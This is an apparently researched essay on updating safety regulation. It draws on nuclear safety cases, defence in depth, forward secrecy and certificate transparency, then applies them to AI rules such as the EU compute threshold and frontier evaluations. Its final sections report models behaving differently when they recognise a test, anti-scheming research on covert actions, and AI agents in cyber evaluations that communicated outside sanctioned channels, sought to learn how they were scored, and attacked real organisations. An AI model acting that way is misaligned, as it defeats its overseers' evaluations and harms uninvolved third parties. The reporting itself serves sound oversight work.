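The NIH told each laboratory which precautions to take, whereas British nuclear regulation leaves more of the work to the operator. Under goal-setting regulation, the law sets a required result, such as reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and the company must show how it will achieve that result. It does this in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases in Britain's nuclear industry to 1965, eight years after a serious reactor fire at Windscale.

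Suppose an operator claims that its reactor will stay cool if the plant loses outside power. This rests on two narrower claims, that the backup generators will start and that nothing will disable them all at once. Test records support the first, and a survey of the highest flood likely at the site supports the second. If a new survey doubles that height, anyone reading the operator's argument can see which claim has lost its support and what depends on it. A rule that only requires two generators leaves the assumption about floods unstated.

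The operator has to keep the safety case up to date from the first designs until the plant is dismantled. British nuclear licences also require periodic safety reviews, usually every ten years, in which the operator compares the plant with current standards, checks how its parts have aged, and examines whether the original assumptions still hold. Offshore oil companies had to write safety cases too after the Piper Alpha platform burned in 1988, killing 167 people.

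A company that writes the safety argument for its own product is obviously tempted to start from the conclusion. Critics call the result "paper safety", and Feakins and colleagues also cite the term "shelf-ware" for safety cases that nobody opens again after approval. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely leaked onto a very hot pipe. The Nimrod's recent safety case had rated such a fire as improbable. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, found in 2009 that the people who prepared and approved the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the document as a way of recording this.

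He suggested renaming safety cases "risk cases", so that the people writing them would look for danger instead of reassurance. According to Feakins and colleagues, Britain's Ministry of Defence considered the idea and rejected it. Changing the name would probably have done less than paying someone independent to look for flaws in the argument. The method depends on how well someone reviews the safety case, and AI developers who have begun to write safety cases will face the same difficulty.

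### How often to review

A ten-year review may suit a reactor, whose pipes age slowly. It does not suit a rule about computers. Suppose the thing a rule measures grows by a factor *g* each year, officials review the rule every *T* years, and each revision takes *L* years to come into force. The figures behind a revised rule are already *L* years old when it takes effect, and it then stays in place for another *T* years. Just before its replacement arrives, the rule is wrong by a factor of

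g^(T + L).

If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, *g* is 2^(1/1.5), or about 1.59. With a review every five years and no delay, the error reaches a factor of 1.59^5, or about ten. The second column below uses a doubling every nine months, because Lenstra and Verheul estimated that the cost of attacking the older public-key systems was halving that fast in the 1990s.

| Review interval and delay | Doubling every 18 months | Doubling every 9 months |
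|---|---|---|
| 1 year, no delay | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 1 year, 2-year delay | 4 | 16 |
| 5 years, no delay | 10 | 102 |
| 5 years, 2-year delay | 25 | 645 |

Frequent reviews do little good if rules take too long to write. To keep a limit within a factor of two when the technology doubles every 18 months, officials need the time between reviews (*T*) and the time to write a rule (*L*) to add up to no more than 18 months. If writing a rule takes two years, no review schedule can achieve that.

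Officials can instead write the expected change into the rule. Lenstra and Verheul published a table of minimum key lengths for each year up to 2040, rising from 70 bits in 2000 to 86 in 2020 and 101 in 2040. A rule that followed such a table would tighten every year without a new decision, and its error would be limited to the error in the forecast. If officials expected computing power to double every 18 months and it actually doubled every 12, a fixed limit would be off by a factor of 32 after five years, while the scheduled limit would be off by a factor of about three.

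This works when the change is steady and raising the number restores the protection, as it does for keys but not for export limits on computers. The formula does not cover sudden, unpredictable discoveries. Lenstra and Verheul warned that "a single bright idea" could make a system much weaker than anyone expected.

The formula also assumes that reviewers change the rule when they should. DES was due for review every five years, and the government reaffirmed it in 1983, 1988 and 1993. By the time AES became the standard, 24 years after DES, a dollar bought about 65,000 times as much computing, assuming that the amount doubled every 18 months.

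### Who has to act

The DES reviews had scheduled dates, and the reviewers had information, since cryptographers had complained about the short key from the beginning. Planned revision works better when the people who assess the evidence do not also decide what to do about it. All five of the programmes that McCray and colleagues found separate the two jobs. A regulator who has defended a limit for years will find it hard to announce that the limit was wrong, and a company that has to pay for a stricter one will find it even harder. Even so, the US Commerce Department relied on the computer industry's forecasts when it set export limits.

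Reviewers also need the authority to tighten a rule as well as loosen it. If they can only loosen it, companies will welcome every review and everyone else will see it as a threat. The EPA can do either with a standard, which gives both sides a reason to supply evidence. The 2026 order tightened the quantum timetable by making the previous administration's 2035 goal for sensitive systems four or five years earlier.

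Finally, somebody must have a duty to act, and somebody else must be able to enforce it. Congress had written the EPA's deadlines into law, so when the agency missed them, opponents could ask a court to make it start. FedScoop reports that the White House budget office now requires each federal agency to appoint a "migration lead" and gave agencies 120 days to produce a plan for replacing their old encryption. That at least identifies a person to ask when the work is late. At Fukushima, no rule required TEPCO to act when its own tsunami estimate rose in 2008.

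## Designs that limit harm when an assumption fails

Even a well-run review can come too late, because an assumption may fail between reviews. Some engineers therefore also plan for graceful failure, which limits harm and keeps recovery possible after an assumption proves false.

For a town at risk of flooding, building a high wall is prevention, and requiring a higher one after a new survey is revision. Putting the hospital's generator on the roof limits the harm if the wall turns out to be too low, because the hospital will still have power.

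David Woods, who studies how people manage complex systems, uses the similar term "graceful extensibility" for a different idea. *Dealing with new kinds of trouble* (2021) explains it as a system's ability to adapt when something happens that nobody planned for. In practice, the people running the system have to improvise, as workers did during the Fukushima accident when they took batteries out of cars to power the control-room instruments. A designer can put a generator on the roof years in advance but can't plan how to use car batteries in an event nobody has imagined. Good design can still help people improvise by leaving them enough time and some working equipment.

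### Failing open and failing closed

Designers can often choose what happens when a safeguard breaks. For example, they can design a lock to fail closed, which keeps everyone out, or to fail open, which lets everyone through.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) recommended "fail-safe defaults" for computers, an idea it traced to a suggestion made in 1965. A system should refuse access unless there is a reason to grant it. Suppose a company protects its payroll file with a list of people who may read it. If someone forgets to list a payroll clerk, the clerk complains and gets access the same morning. If the company instead lists the people who may not read the file, someone may forget to add an employee who has just been fired. That person can keep reading the file and has no reason to report the mistake.

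Failing closed is more dangerous when people need to get out. If a fire cuts the power to an office with electric locks, the doors should open from the inside, because a trapped person may die, which is worse than a theft. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* gives the example of a shop's emergency exit, which lets people out in an emergency but doesn't let outsiders in. A door can therefore fail closed to people entering while still letting people leave.

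The internet repairs described earlier also differ in this way. DNSSEC fails closed when a signature is wrong, whereas routers fail open when a route has no authorization. People may switch off a safeguard that fails closed too often.

### Five levels of defence

Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended locks that need two keys, held by different people, so that a single accident or betrayal is not enough to open them. Reactor engineers extend this idea to a whole plant. Defence in depth means successive safeguards arranged so that the failure of one does not by itself cause harm. The IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996) describes five levels:

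| Level | Aim | Main means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent faults and abnormal operation | Cautious design, good construction and operation |
| 2 | Detect faults and bring the plant back to normal | Control systems and monitoring |
| 3 | Control the accidents the plant was designed for | Safety systems, such as emergency cooling |
| 4 | Control worse accidents and limit the damage | Containment, extra equipment and trained staff |
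| 5 | Protect people after a large release of radiation | Emergency response outside the plant |

Early versions of defence in depth stopped at level 3. Engineers added levels 4 and 5 after studying severe accidents, including Three Mile Island, where operators cut back the emergency cooling, a level 3 safeguard, but the containment held. The IAEA's 2024 *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* still uses the same five levels.

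Prevention still comes first, because a plant becomes harder to predict once it leaves its normal state. The IAEA also warns that operators may not rely on emergency plans to make up for a poor design, or keep a reactor running without one safeguard just because the others still work.

### When safeguards fail together

The IAEA calls the independence of the levels a key element of the whole approach, and simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose two safeguards each fail once in 100 demands, and harm follows only if both fail. If their failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000 demands.

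Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from something that disables both, such as a flood. If *p* is the chance that one safeguard fails and *β* is the share of failures with a common cause, the chance that all of *n* safeguards fail is roughly

*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)^*n*.

The first term is the probability of a shared failure, and the second is the probability that the safeguards fail separately at the same time. With two safeguards, the sum is 0.001 + 0.009^2, or about 0.00108. Both fail about once in 1,000 demands, more than ten times as often as in the first calculation.

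| Number of safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 999 |

A third safeguard in the path of the same flood hardly helps, and one out of the flood's reach would help far more even if it were much less reliable. If it failed once in ten demands, for reasons unrelated to the other two safeguards' failures, all three would fail together only about once in 9,250 demands. The same arithmetic applies when AI developers stack several safeguards with similar weaknesses.

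The IAEA recommends separation and diversity to make it less likely that a single cause will disable several components. If two identical pumps are in different buildings, one can keep working after a fire in the other's building, but the same design flaw may stop both. Using two different designs makes a shared flaw less likely, but if both pumps are in one basement, a single fire may stop them both. Protecting against both fires and design flaws therefore requires pumps of different designs in different places.

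Independence also makes safety easier to measure. Engineers can find out whether a pump fails once in 100 starts by testing it a few thousand times. If three such safeguards are truly independent, similar tests of each can support a claim that all three fail together once in a million times. A single safeguard would need millions of tests to support a claim of the same failure rate. But the shared fraction, *β*, is hard to measure because ordinary tests do not include floods. The IAEA lists common-cause effects among the topics that probability studies handle poorly, and Lewis and colleagues had criticised the 1975 reactor study for the same weakness.

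### Pumps for an unknown disaster

After Fukushima, the NRC told American plants to recalculate the floods and earthquakes they might face. In March 2012 it also ordered them to prepare for losing their power and cooling, whatever the cause. The industry called its approach FLEX, after the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Diverse and Flexible Coping Strategies (FLEX) Implementation Guide* (2012).

The NRC order set out three phases. First, operators keep the fuel cool with whatever installed equipment still works, such as batteries and steam-driven pumps. They then connect portable pumps and generators stored on the site. Finally, they bring in enough equipment and supplies from elsewhere to continue indefinitely. Nuclear Engineering International describes plans to keep one portable set inside the plant and another elsewhere on the site, and to buy more sets than there are reactors. Plants would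 also have several places to connect hoses and cables, in case damage made some unusable.

In 2019 the NRC turned the order into a permanent rule, 10 CFR 50.155, *Mitigation of beyond-design-basis events*. The rule requires each plant to plan for losing all alternating-current power and, for most designs, also losing normal access to the river, lake or sea that carries away its heat. The plan must work for the whole site, because a disaster may disable several reactors at once.

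Engineers used to choose an accident and work out the damage. Under the new rule they start with the damage, and the cause hardly matters. A portable pump, for example, can cool a reactor whether a storm or a hacker cut off the power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019) records that members of the public asked the commission to name particular dangers, including solar storms, cyberattacks on the power grid and gas-pipe explosions. The commission declined because there was no limit to the events that might exceed a plant's design.

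But the pump has to survive the disaster, and for that the rule again relies on prediction. It requires plants to give this equipment "reasonable" protection only against natural events as large as those assumed in the plant's design. The commission's staff had wanted protection against the recalculated floods and earthquakes. In January 2019 the commissioners voted 3–2 to remove that requirement, according to *NRC Guts a Critical Safety Regulation* (2019) by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a longtime critic of the NRC. The group noted that about two-thirds of American plants had found flood hazards beyond their original design. At the Palisades plant in Michigan, the new estimate for flooding from intense local rain was more than 25 feet above the old one.

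Jeff Baran, one of the two commissioners who dissented, called the change "a complete U-turn" in a Nuclear Regulatory Commission letter (2019) to the Senate. He also objected that the majority had dropped requirements for staffing, communications and regular drills. Industry guidance still calls for a drill every eight years, but one member of the public had argued that skills would fade and plants should practise at least every three years.

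The majority's defence was partly legal. The commission could impose new requirements on existing plants only if they were necessary for adequate protection, or if they made plants substantially safer at a justifiable cost. The majority thought the 2012 orders already gave adequate protection, and said detailed requirements might prevent plants from finding better methods. World Nuclear News' *NRC issues final rule on Fukushima lessons* reports that the NRC would continue to examine the new flood and earthquake estimates outside the rule and could still order changes at particular plants. Baran replied that such changes were never meant to replace a general requirement.

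The argument for flexibility is reasonable for staffing or the choice of pump, but weak for the height of a flood. Plants bought this equipment for disasters worse than their designers had planned for, but the rule requires protection only against the ones they did plan for. If a flood can reach both the installed and portable pumps, both can fail from the same cause. Equipment from outside may still arrive in time, and some plants may have voluntarily moved their pumps to higher ground. The rule's wording on protection had not changed as of July 2026.

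### Protecting old messages after a theft

Internet engineers take a similar approach by assuming that someone will eventually steal a server's key. A web server proves its identity with a private key that it may keep for a year or more. In an older form of web encryption, the browser chose a key for each session and sent it to the server, encrypted with the server's public key. An eavesdropper who recorded this traffic could steal the server's private key years later and decrypt all of it.

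Forward secrecy protects past messages if someone steals a server's long-term key. For each connection, the browser and the server agree on session keys through a Diffie-Hellman exchange with new secret numbers, and the server uses its long-term key only to sign its half of the exchange. Both computers delete the secret numbers and the session keys when they no longer need them. The thief can still impersonate the server until the owner replaces the long-term key, but cannot use it to decrypt recordings of earlier connections.

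In April 2014 researchers revealed Heartbleed, a bug in a widely used encryption library that let strangers read parts of a server's memory, sometimes including the private key. Operators had to replace keys that might have leaked, but where they had used forward secrecy, a stolen key could not decrypt traffic recorded earlier. In 2018 TLS 1.3 dropped the older method, which lacked forward secrecy. Some banks had objected because they used copies of their servers' keys to inspect their own traffic for fraud and intrusions.

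Forward secrecy keeps one stolen key from exposing every session, but sessions can still share other weaknesses, such as the reused prime numbers that the Logjam attack exploited. It also does not protect recorded traffic from a future quantum computer if the key exchange used older methods that such a computer could break.

### Making false certificates visible

A dishonest or hacked certificate issuer can endanger any website, whereas a stolen server key endangers one. In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued website certificates, and created more than 500 false ones. Someone used a false Google certificate to intercept traffic from roughly 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all of them in Iran. DigiNotar noticed the break-in in July and cancelled the false certificates it found, but it missed the one for Google and did not warn the public. The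 attack became known in late August, after a man in Iran reported a warning from his Chrome browser, which had its own list of acceptable issuers for Google's sites.

Browsers trusted many issuers, and most of them could vouch for any website. Adding an issuer therefore increased the risk, because an attacker needed to break into only one. If each of 100 issuers had an independent 1% chance of a break-in in a given year, the chance of at least one break-in that year would be about 63%.

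Google engineers responded with certificate transparency, a system of public logs. The IETF published a specification for it in 2013. An issuer sends each new certificate to several logs, and each log returns a signed promise to publish it soon. The browser rejects a certificate that comes without enough of these promises. A website's owner can watch the logs for certificates that nobody at the site requested and have them cancelled.

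Saltzer and Schroeder described this general strategy in 1975 as "compromise recording". They compared it to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can easily get at the papers, but only by damaging the cabinet, so the owner will know. They thought the method worked poorly on computers because a clever intruder could erase the evidence.

Certificate logs make such erasures detectable. A log computes a short fingerprint of every certificate, combines the fingerprints in pairs, and keeps combining the results in pairs until one is left. It then signs and publishes this last fingerprint. If someone later changes or removes a certificate, the last fingerprint no longer matches the copies that other people have kept. Checking one certificate in a log of a billion takes only about 30 fingerprints, because 2^30 is about a billion.

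In September 2015 Google learned from public logs that a company owned by Symantec, then one of the largest issuers, had created a certificate for Google's domain that Google had never requested. Symantec said this had happened during testing. Chrome has required public logging for all newly issued certificates since April 2018.

Logging doesn't stop an attacker from using a false certificate before anyone notices it, so it would have done little for an Iranian dissident whose email the police had already read. Many owners of small websites also never check the logs. Logging mainly helps by making an attack likely to end sooner and by preventing a careless issuer from keeping quiet about it, as DigiNotar did.

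### Can safeguards cause accidents?

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that adding safeguards would always make dangerous systems safer. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he argued that some systems have so many interacting parts that nobody can foresee every combination of faults. If the parts are also tightly coupled, so that one step quickly leads to the next, operators have no time to work out what is happening. He called accidents in such systems "normal" because he thought occasional ones were unavoidable. Each new safeguard adds parts, connections and alarms, and managers may come to believe that they can run the system harder because of it.

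Perrow discussed the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit, where some of the fuel melted in October 1966. A loose metal plate had blocked the flow of coolant. Designers had added the plate late in the project as a safety measure, in case the fuel ever melted.

The political scientist Scott Sagan found that an American safeguard against false alarms of nuclear attack could have caused one. In the 1960s the Air Force kept a bomber flying near its early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland. If the base stopped responding, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it or its communications had failed. In January 1968 one of these bombers caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. There was no nuclear explosion, but one could have looked like the attack that the crew was there to confirm or rule out.

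The reply to Perrow came mainly from researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin. In the 1980s they began studying what they called high-reliability organisations, which do dangerous work with very few serious accidents. They observed air traffic controllers, nuclear plant operators and the crews of American aircraft carriers. On a carrier, jets land in quick succession on a short, crowded deck, and many of the crew are young and leave after a few years. The researchers attributed the safety record to constant training, several people watching the same operation, and a willingness to learn from small mistakes. In an emergency, decisions passed to whoever knew most about the problem, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing.

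Perrow and Sagan were not convinced, because these organisations had plenty of money and could practise their most dangerous tasks every day, and their good record may partly reflect luck. Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found that the history of near misses with nuclear weapons fitted Perrow's better. Neither he nor Perrow showed that redundancy is useless.

Their objection is strongest against adding another copy of an existing safeguard. In the earlier example, a third safeguard exposed to the same flood prevented only about 8 failures in every 100,000 demands. If it caused more new accidents than that, the plant would be safer without it. Perrow's argument is weaker against a portable pump kept in a shed, because the pump does not interact with the reactor until someone connects it. But the Berkeley research offers little reassurance about the pump,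 since a crew that practises once every eight years has little in common with one that lands aircraft every day.

### Time for a second response

These designs help only if the harm that follows the first failure is slow enough for people to interrupt, local enough to contain, or reversible enough to repair.

According to the IAEA, reactor accidents usually leave workers time to find out what has failed and restore it before the fuel is badly damaged. FLEX depends on that time. Suppose a plant's batteries can keep the fuel cool for eight hours, and workers need two hours to understand the problem and five to connect a pump. They have one hour to spare. If fallen trees delay them by two hours, the fuel may start to melt before they connect the pump, even though the pump works.

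Forward secrecy limits how far the harm spreads, because a stolen key no longer exposes years of old messages. Certificate transparency depends more on whether the harm can be reversed. A website's owner can have a false certificate cancelled, and a bank can refund money stolen with it, but nobody can make stolen information secret again.

Some failures leave no time for a second response. The IAEA accepts that engineers may have no practical way to provide independent levels of defence against the sudden failure of the steel vessel around a reactor's core. It recommends preventing that failure through better materials, regular inspections and wider safety margins. Portable pumps cannot replace these measures, because a burst vessel cannot hold the water they supply.

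## AI safety rules already overtaken by the systems they cover

The main laws and company policies for the most capable AI models date from 2023 and 2024. The lawmakers and companies that wrote them assumed that the amount of computing used to train a model indicates how dangerous it is, that tests can measure what the model can do, that testers can keep it contained, and that developers will keep promises that cost them money. By late 2026, there was strong evidence against the first three assumptions, and the fourth had proved only partly true.

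### Training compute as a proxy for danger

Developers train a language model by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts text well. This takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, which engineers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A common estimate is

training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens,

where tokens are the short pieces of text the model learns from. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

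The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold for the total compute used to train a model. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Act treats such a model as a systemic risk, and its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The law firm Pinsent Masons says a developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk.

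Lawmakers expected the threshold to become outdated. AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's preamble, describes it as an initial threshold that should change as algorithms and hardware improve. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission can do this by a delegated act, which the European Parliament and national governments can block but not rewrite. But Article 51 sets no date for a review, unlike the American law on air-quality standards.

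It is also unclear what danger the compute threshold is meant to mark. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues that lawmakers used "systemic risk" less as a concrete threshold than as a stand-in for their own uncertainty about these models. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) points out that neither the EU nor the US government justified its number. The US number, 10^26, came from a 2023 executive order that the government has since revoked.

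### Ordinary models above, capable models below

The research group Epoch AI lists 33 models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and 22 more that might have. The list seems to end in mid-2025, so the current total is higher. Many developers do not publish the figures needed to calculate training compute directly, so Epoch estimates it for some of their models from test scores. These estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

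The models on the list differ greatly. Grok-3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025, was trained with about 46 times the threshold amount of compute. Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, from 2024, used less than twice the threshold and was never among the world's most capable models. More models like Nemotron-4 will cross the threshold as computing gets cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

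Meanwhile, developers have learned to train capable models with less computing power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) estimates that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and describes the model as near the state of the art in August 2025. That is less than a third of the threshold and about a sixth of what Nvidia used for Nemotron, a weaker model. The law presumes that Nemotron poses a systemic risk but makes no such presumption about V3.

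These two errors come from two trends. Epoch estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.6-fold a year. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls 3- to 60-fold a year. The table uses the slowest of those estimates, 3-fold a year. It starts with OpenAI's GPT-4, which was released in March 2023 and took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

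| Years after GPT-4 | Largest training run (FLOP) | New model as capable as GPT-4 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| 1 | 9.7 × 10^25 | 7.0 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 4.4 × 10^26 | 2.3 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 2.0 × 10^27 | 7.8 × 10^23 |

Grok-3 fits the middle column well, since it appeared almost two years after GPT-4 and took about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. On the slow estimate, a developer could have matched GPT-4 using less compute than the threshold by about November 2023, a month before EU negotiators reached their final agreement on the Act. The fastest estimate, 60-fold a year, cannot have held for long. Three years of progress at that rate would let someone train a model as good as GPT-4 in about half a week on a single AI chip from 2020, and nobody has come close to that.

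A developer can also improve a model after the main training run. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) cites research finding that such improvements can help a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. They usually take only about 1% of the compute used in the original run, so including them in the total, as the EU does, hardly changes it. *Beyond Training* (2026) points to a larger gap. A model can often give better answers if it does more computing each time someone uses it, and the threshold does not count this computing at all.

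Officials also can't easily check the figures they receive. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that neither the EU nor the United States had set up an independent technical way to confirm a developer's compute total or find unreported training runs.

### A first filter

Hooker concludes from the success of small models that fixed thresholds are shortsighted and likely to fail. One of her examples is Meta's Llama-3 8B, which easily outperforms Falcon 180B although Falcon has more than 22 times as many parameters. Comparing parameters overstates her case, because Meta trained Llama on much more text, about 15 trillion tokens compared with 3.5 trillion for Falcon. The formula gives 7 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama and 4 × 10^24 for Falcon, a gap of about fivefold. A compute threshold set between those two figures would still cover Falcon and miss the better model.

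Heim and Koessler accept that training compute is a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk. They defend it as an initial filter for identifying which models officials should examine, after which evaluations should determine what safeguards a model needs. Developers can estimate training compute before training starts, when there is no model to test. Calculating it costs little, and outsiders can in principle check it without learning trade secrets. A compute threshold also spares small companies that could never afford a large training run. No other measure they considered had all these advantages.

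This defence works well when the filter catches an ordinary model, because the developer does some unnecessary paperwork and officials lose some time. But if the filter misses a dangerous model, nobody may examine it until the Commission notices and designates it. A filter should therefore catch too many models rather than too few, but governments have mostly pressed the Commission to do the opposite.

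France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). In October 2025 the Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025) released an outside study that also recommended raising it. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) proposed 10^26 FLOP and a review twice a year. They wanted officials to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models and thought the existing threshold caught older models that probably posed no systemic risk.

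They also noted that better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Officials therefore have to decide what the threshold is for. It should rise with the largest training runs if they want early warning of new capabilities, but fall if they want to cover every model with a particular dangerous capability. A single threshold cannot serve both purposes. At 10^26 FLOP, a developer could use 33 times as much compute as DeepSeek used for V3 without exceeding it.

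The higher threshold would also have become outdated quickly. At 4.6-fold growth a year, raising the threshold tenfold makes up for about 18 months of growth. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, more than Erben and colleagues wanted officials to handle, and over 200 by 2030. If officials reviewed the threshold every six months and each change took three months to come into force, it would still fall behind by a factor of about three before each update. Erben and colleagues suggested a threshold that adjusts automatically to a tenth of the largest known training run. That would keep the list of covered models short, but a model's rank is a poor guide to whether it is dangerous.

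In April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The EU amended other parts of the Act that summer, as the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) shows, but the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still set the threshold at 10^25.

Technology outpaced this rule even though its makers foresaw the problem and gave the Commission the power to deal with it. Negotiators settled on the threshold in December 2023. A reasonable date for its failure is December 2024, when DeepSeek released V3, and 19 months later the threshold had not changed. The duties attached to it began to apply only in August 2025, so the assumption behind it had failed before any developer had to comply. Part of the delay comes from disagreement over whether to raise or lower the threshold.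 But the Commission could have added capability tests to the criteria without settling that, because Article 51 also directs it to supplement the benchmarks.

### Tests that were too easy

Companies' own rules rely more on testing. A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published policy that ties safeguards to the dangerous capabilities its models reach. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, a model that reaches the "High" level of cyberattack capability needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. The company can follow such a policy only if it can tell which level a model has reached.

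METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, publishes one of the best-known measures of general ability. It gives models software and research tasks and records how long skilled people take to do the same work. It then fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a horizon of 214 minutes for GPT-5, which was released in August 2025.

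METR can't find that crossing point without tasks that the model fails, just as a spelling test for ten-year-olds can't rank adults who all score nearly full marks. In spring 2026 METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and could say only that its horizon was at least 16 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In June METR said its figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust. Writing harder tasks is slow and expensive, because someone has to pay skilled people to spend days on each one to find out how long it takes.

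Scores also depend on the software around the model. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles with the foundation's standard software. It also reported a score of 99.9% with software that used features OpenAI designed to manage the model's memory. A developer that tested only with the standard software would have badly underestimated what customers could get the model to do.

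Some tests contain errors too. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test. It found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions, which made the models look weaker than they were.

When tests stop giving clear results, a developer has to rely on judgement. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level in cyberattacks, and on 1 September it assigned the model to that level. This is a sensible way to handle doubt, but decisions that the frameworks were supposed to base on measurement now depend on how cautious managers are, and managers may become less cautious when a product is late.

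### Models that recognise a test

Testers also need a model to behave during a test as it would elsewhere. Volkswagen's engineers programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and run cleanly until it ended, so the cars passed for years while polluting heavily on the road. An AI model can do the same without an engineer programming it to, because its training data includes a great deal of writing about AI testing and test scenarios often look artificial.

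In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing.

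Recognising a test does harm only if the model then behaves differently. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take "covert actions", such as hiding information from its users or deliberately doing badly on a task. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%, but the trained model also wrote more often in its reasoning that it might be in a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, covert actions became rarer if it described the situation as a test and more common if it did not. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use.

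This weakens tests of how a model tends to behave more than tests of what it can do. Solving a hard problem shows that a model is capable of it, regardless of how the model interpreted the situation. A failure is less conclusive because the model may have held back, yet safety frameworks rely on failures as evidence that a model is still below a dangerous level of capability.

The assumption that tests can measure these capabilities was reasonable when the first frameworks appeared in 2023, because models then failed plenty of tasks and rarely commented on being tested. Technology overtook this assumption for METR's tasks in spring 2026. METR acknowledged this publicly by May, which was unusually quick and honest, but it was still short of suitable tasks in June. Developers have been slower to respond to models recognising tests. The evidence for this was public by mid-2025, but more than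 a year later developers were still using behaviour in artificial scenarios to support their safety claims.

### Tests that reached real targets

Testers find out whether a model can carry out a cyberattack by letting it try in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from the outside world so that an attack can damage only practice targets. Everyone involved had assumed that the test was safe.

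Between 11 and 13 July 2026, someone attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for much of the industry. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that the attackers were probably its own AI agents, which had been taking part in a cyber evaluation. AI agents are programs that use a model to carry out long tasks. OpenAI published its account in August as *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

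METR investigated separately and reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them, rather than to steal the answers.

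OpenAI had relied on two barriers, one between the agents and the internet and another between each agent and the others. Both failed in the same incident. In addition, whatever leads one agent to misbehave may well affect hundreds built on the same or similar models.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during evaluations, in incidents going back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the company had set up the evaluations incorrectly and that malicious code from one model, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident.

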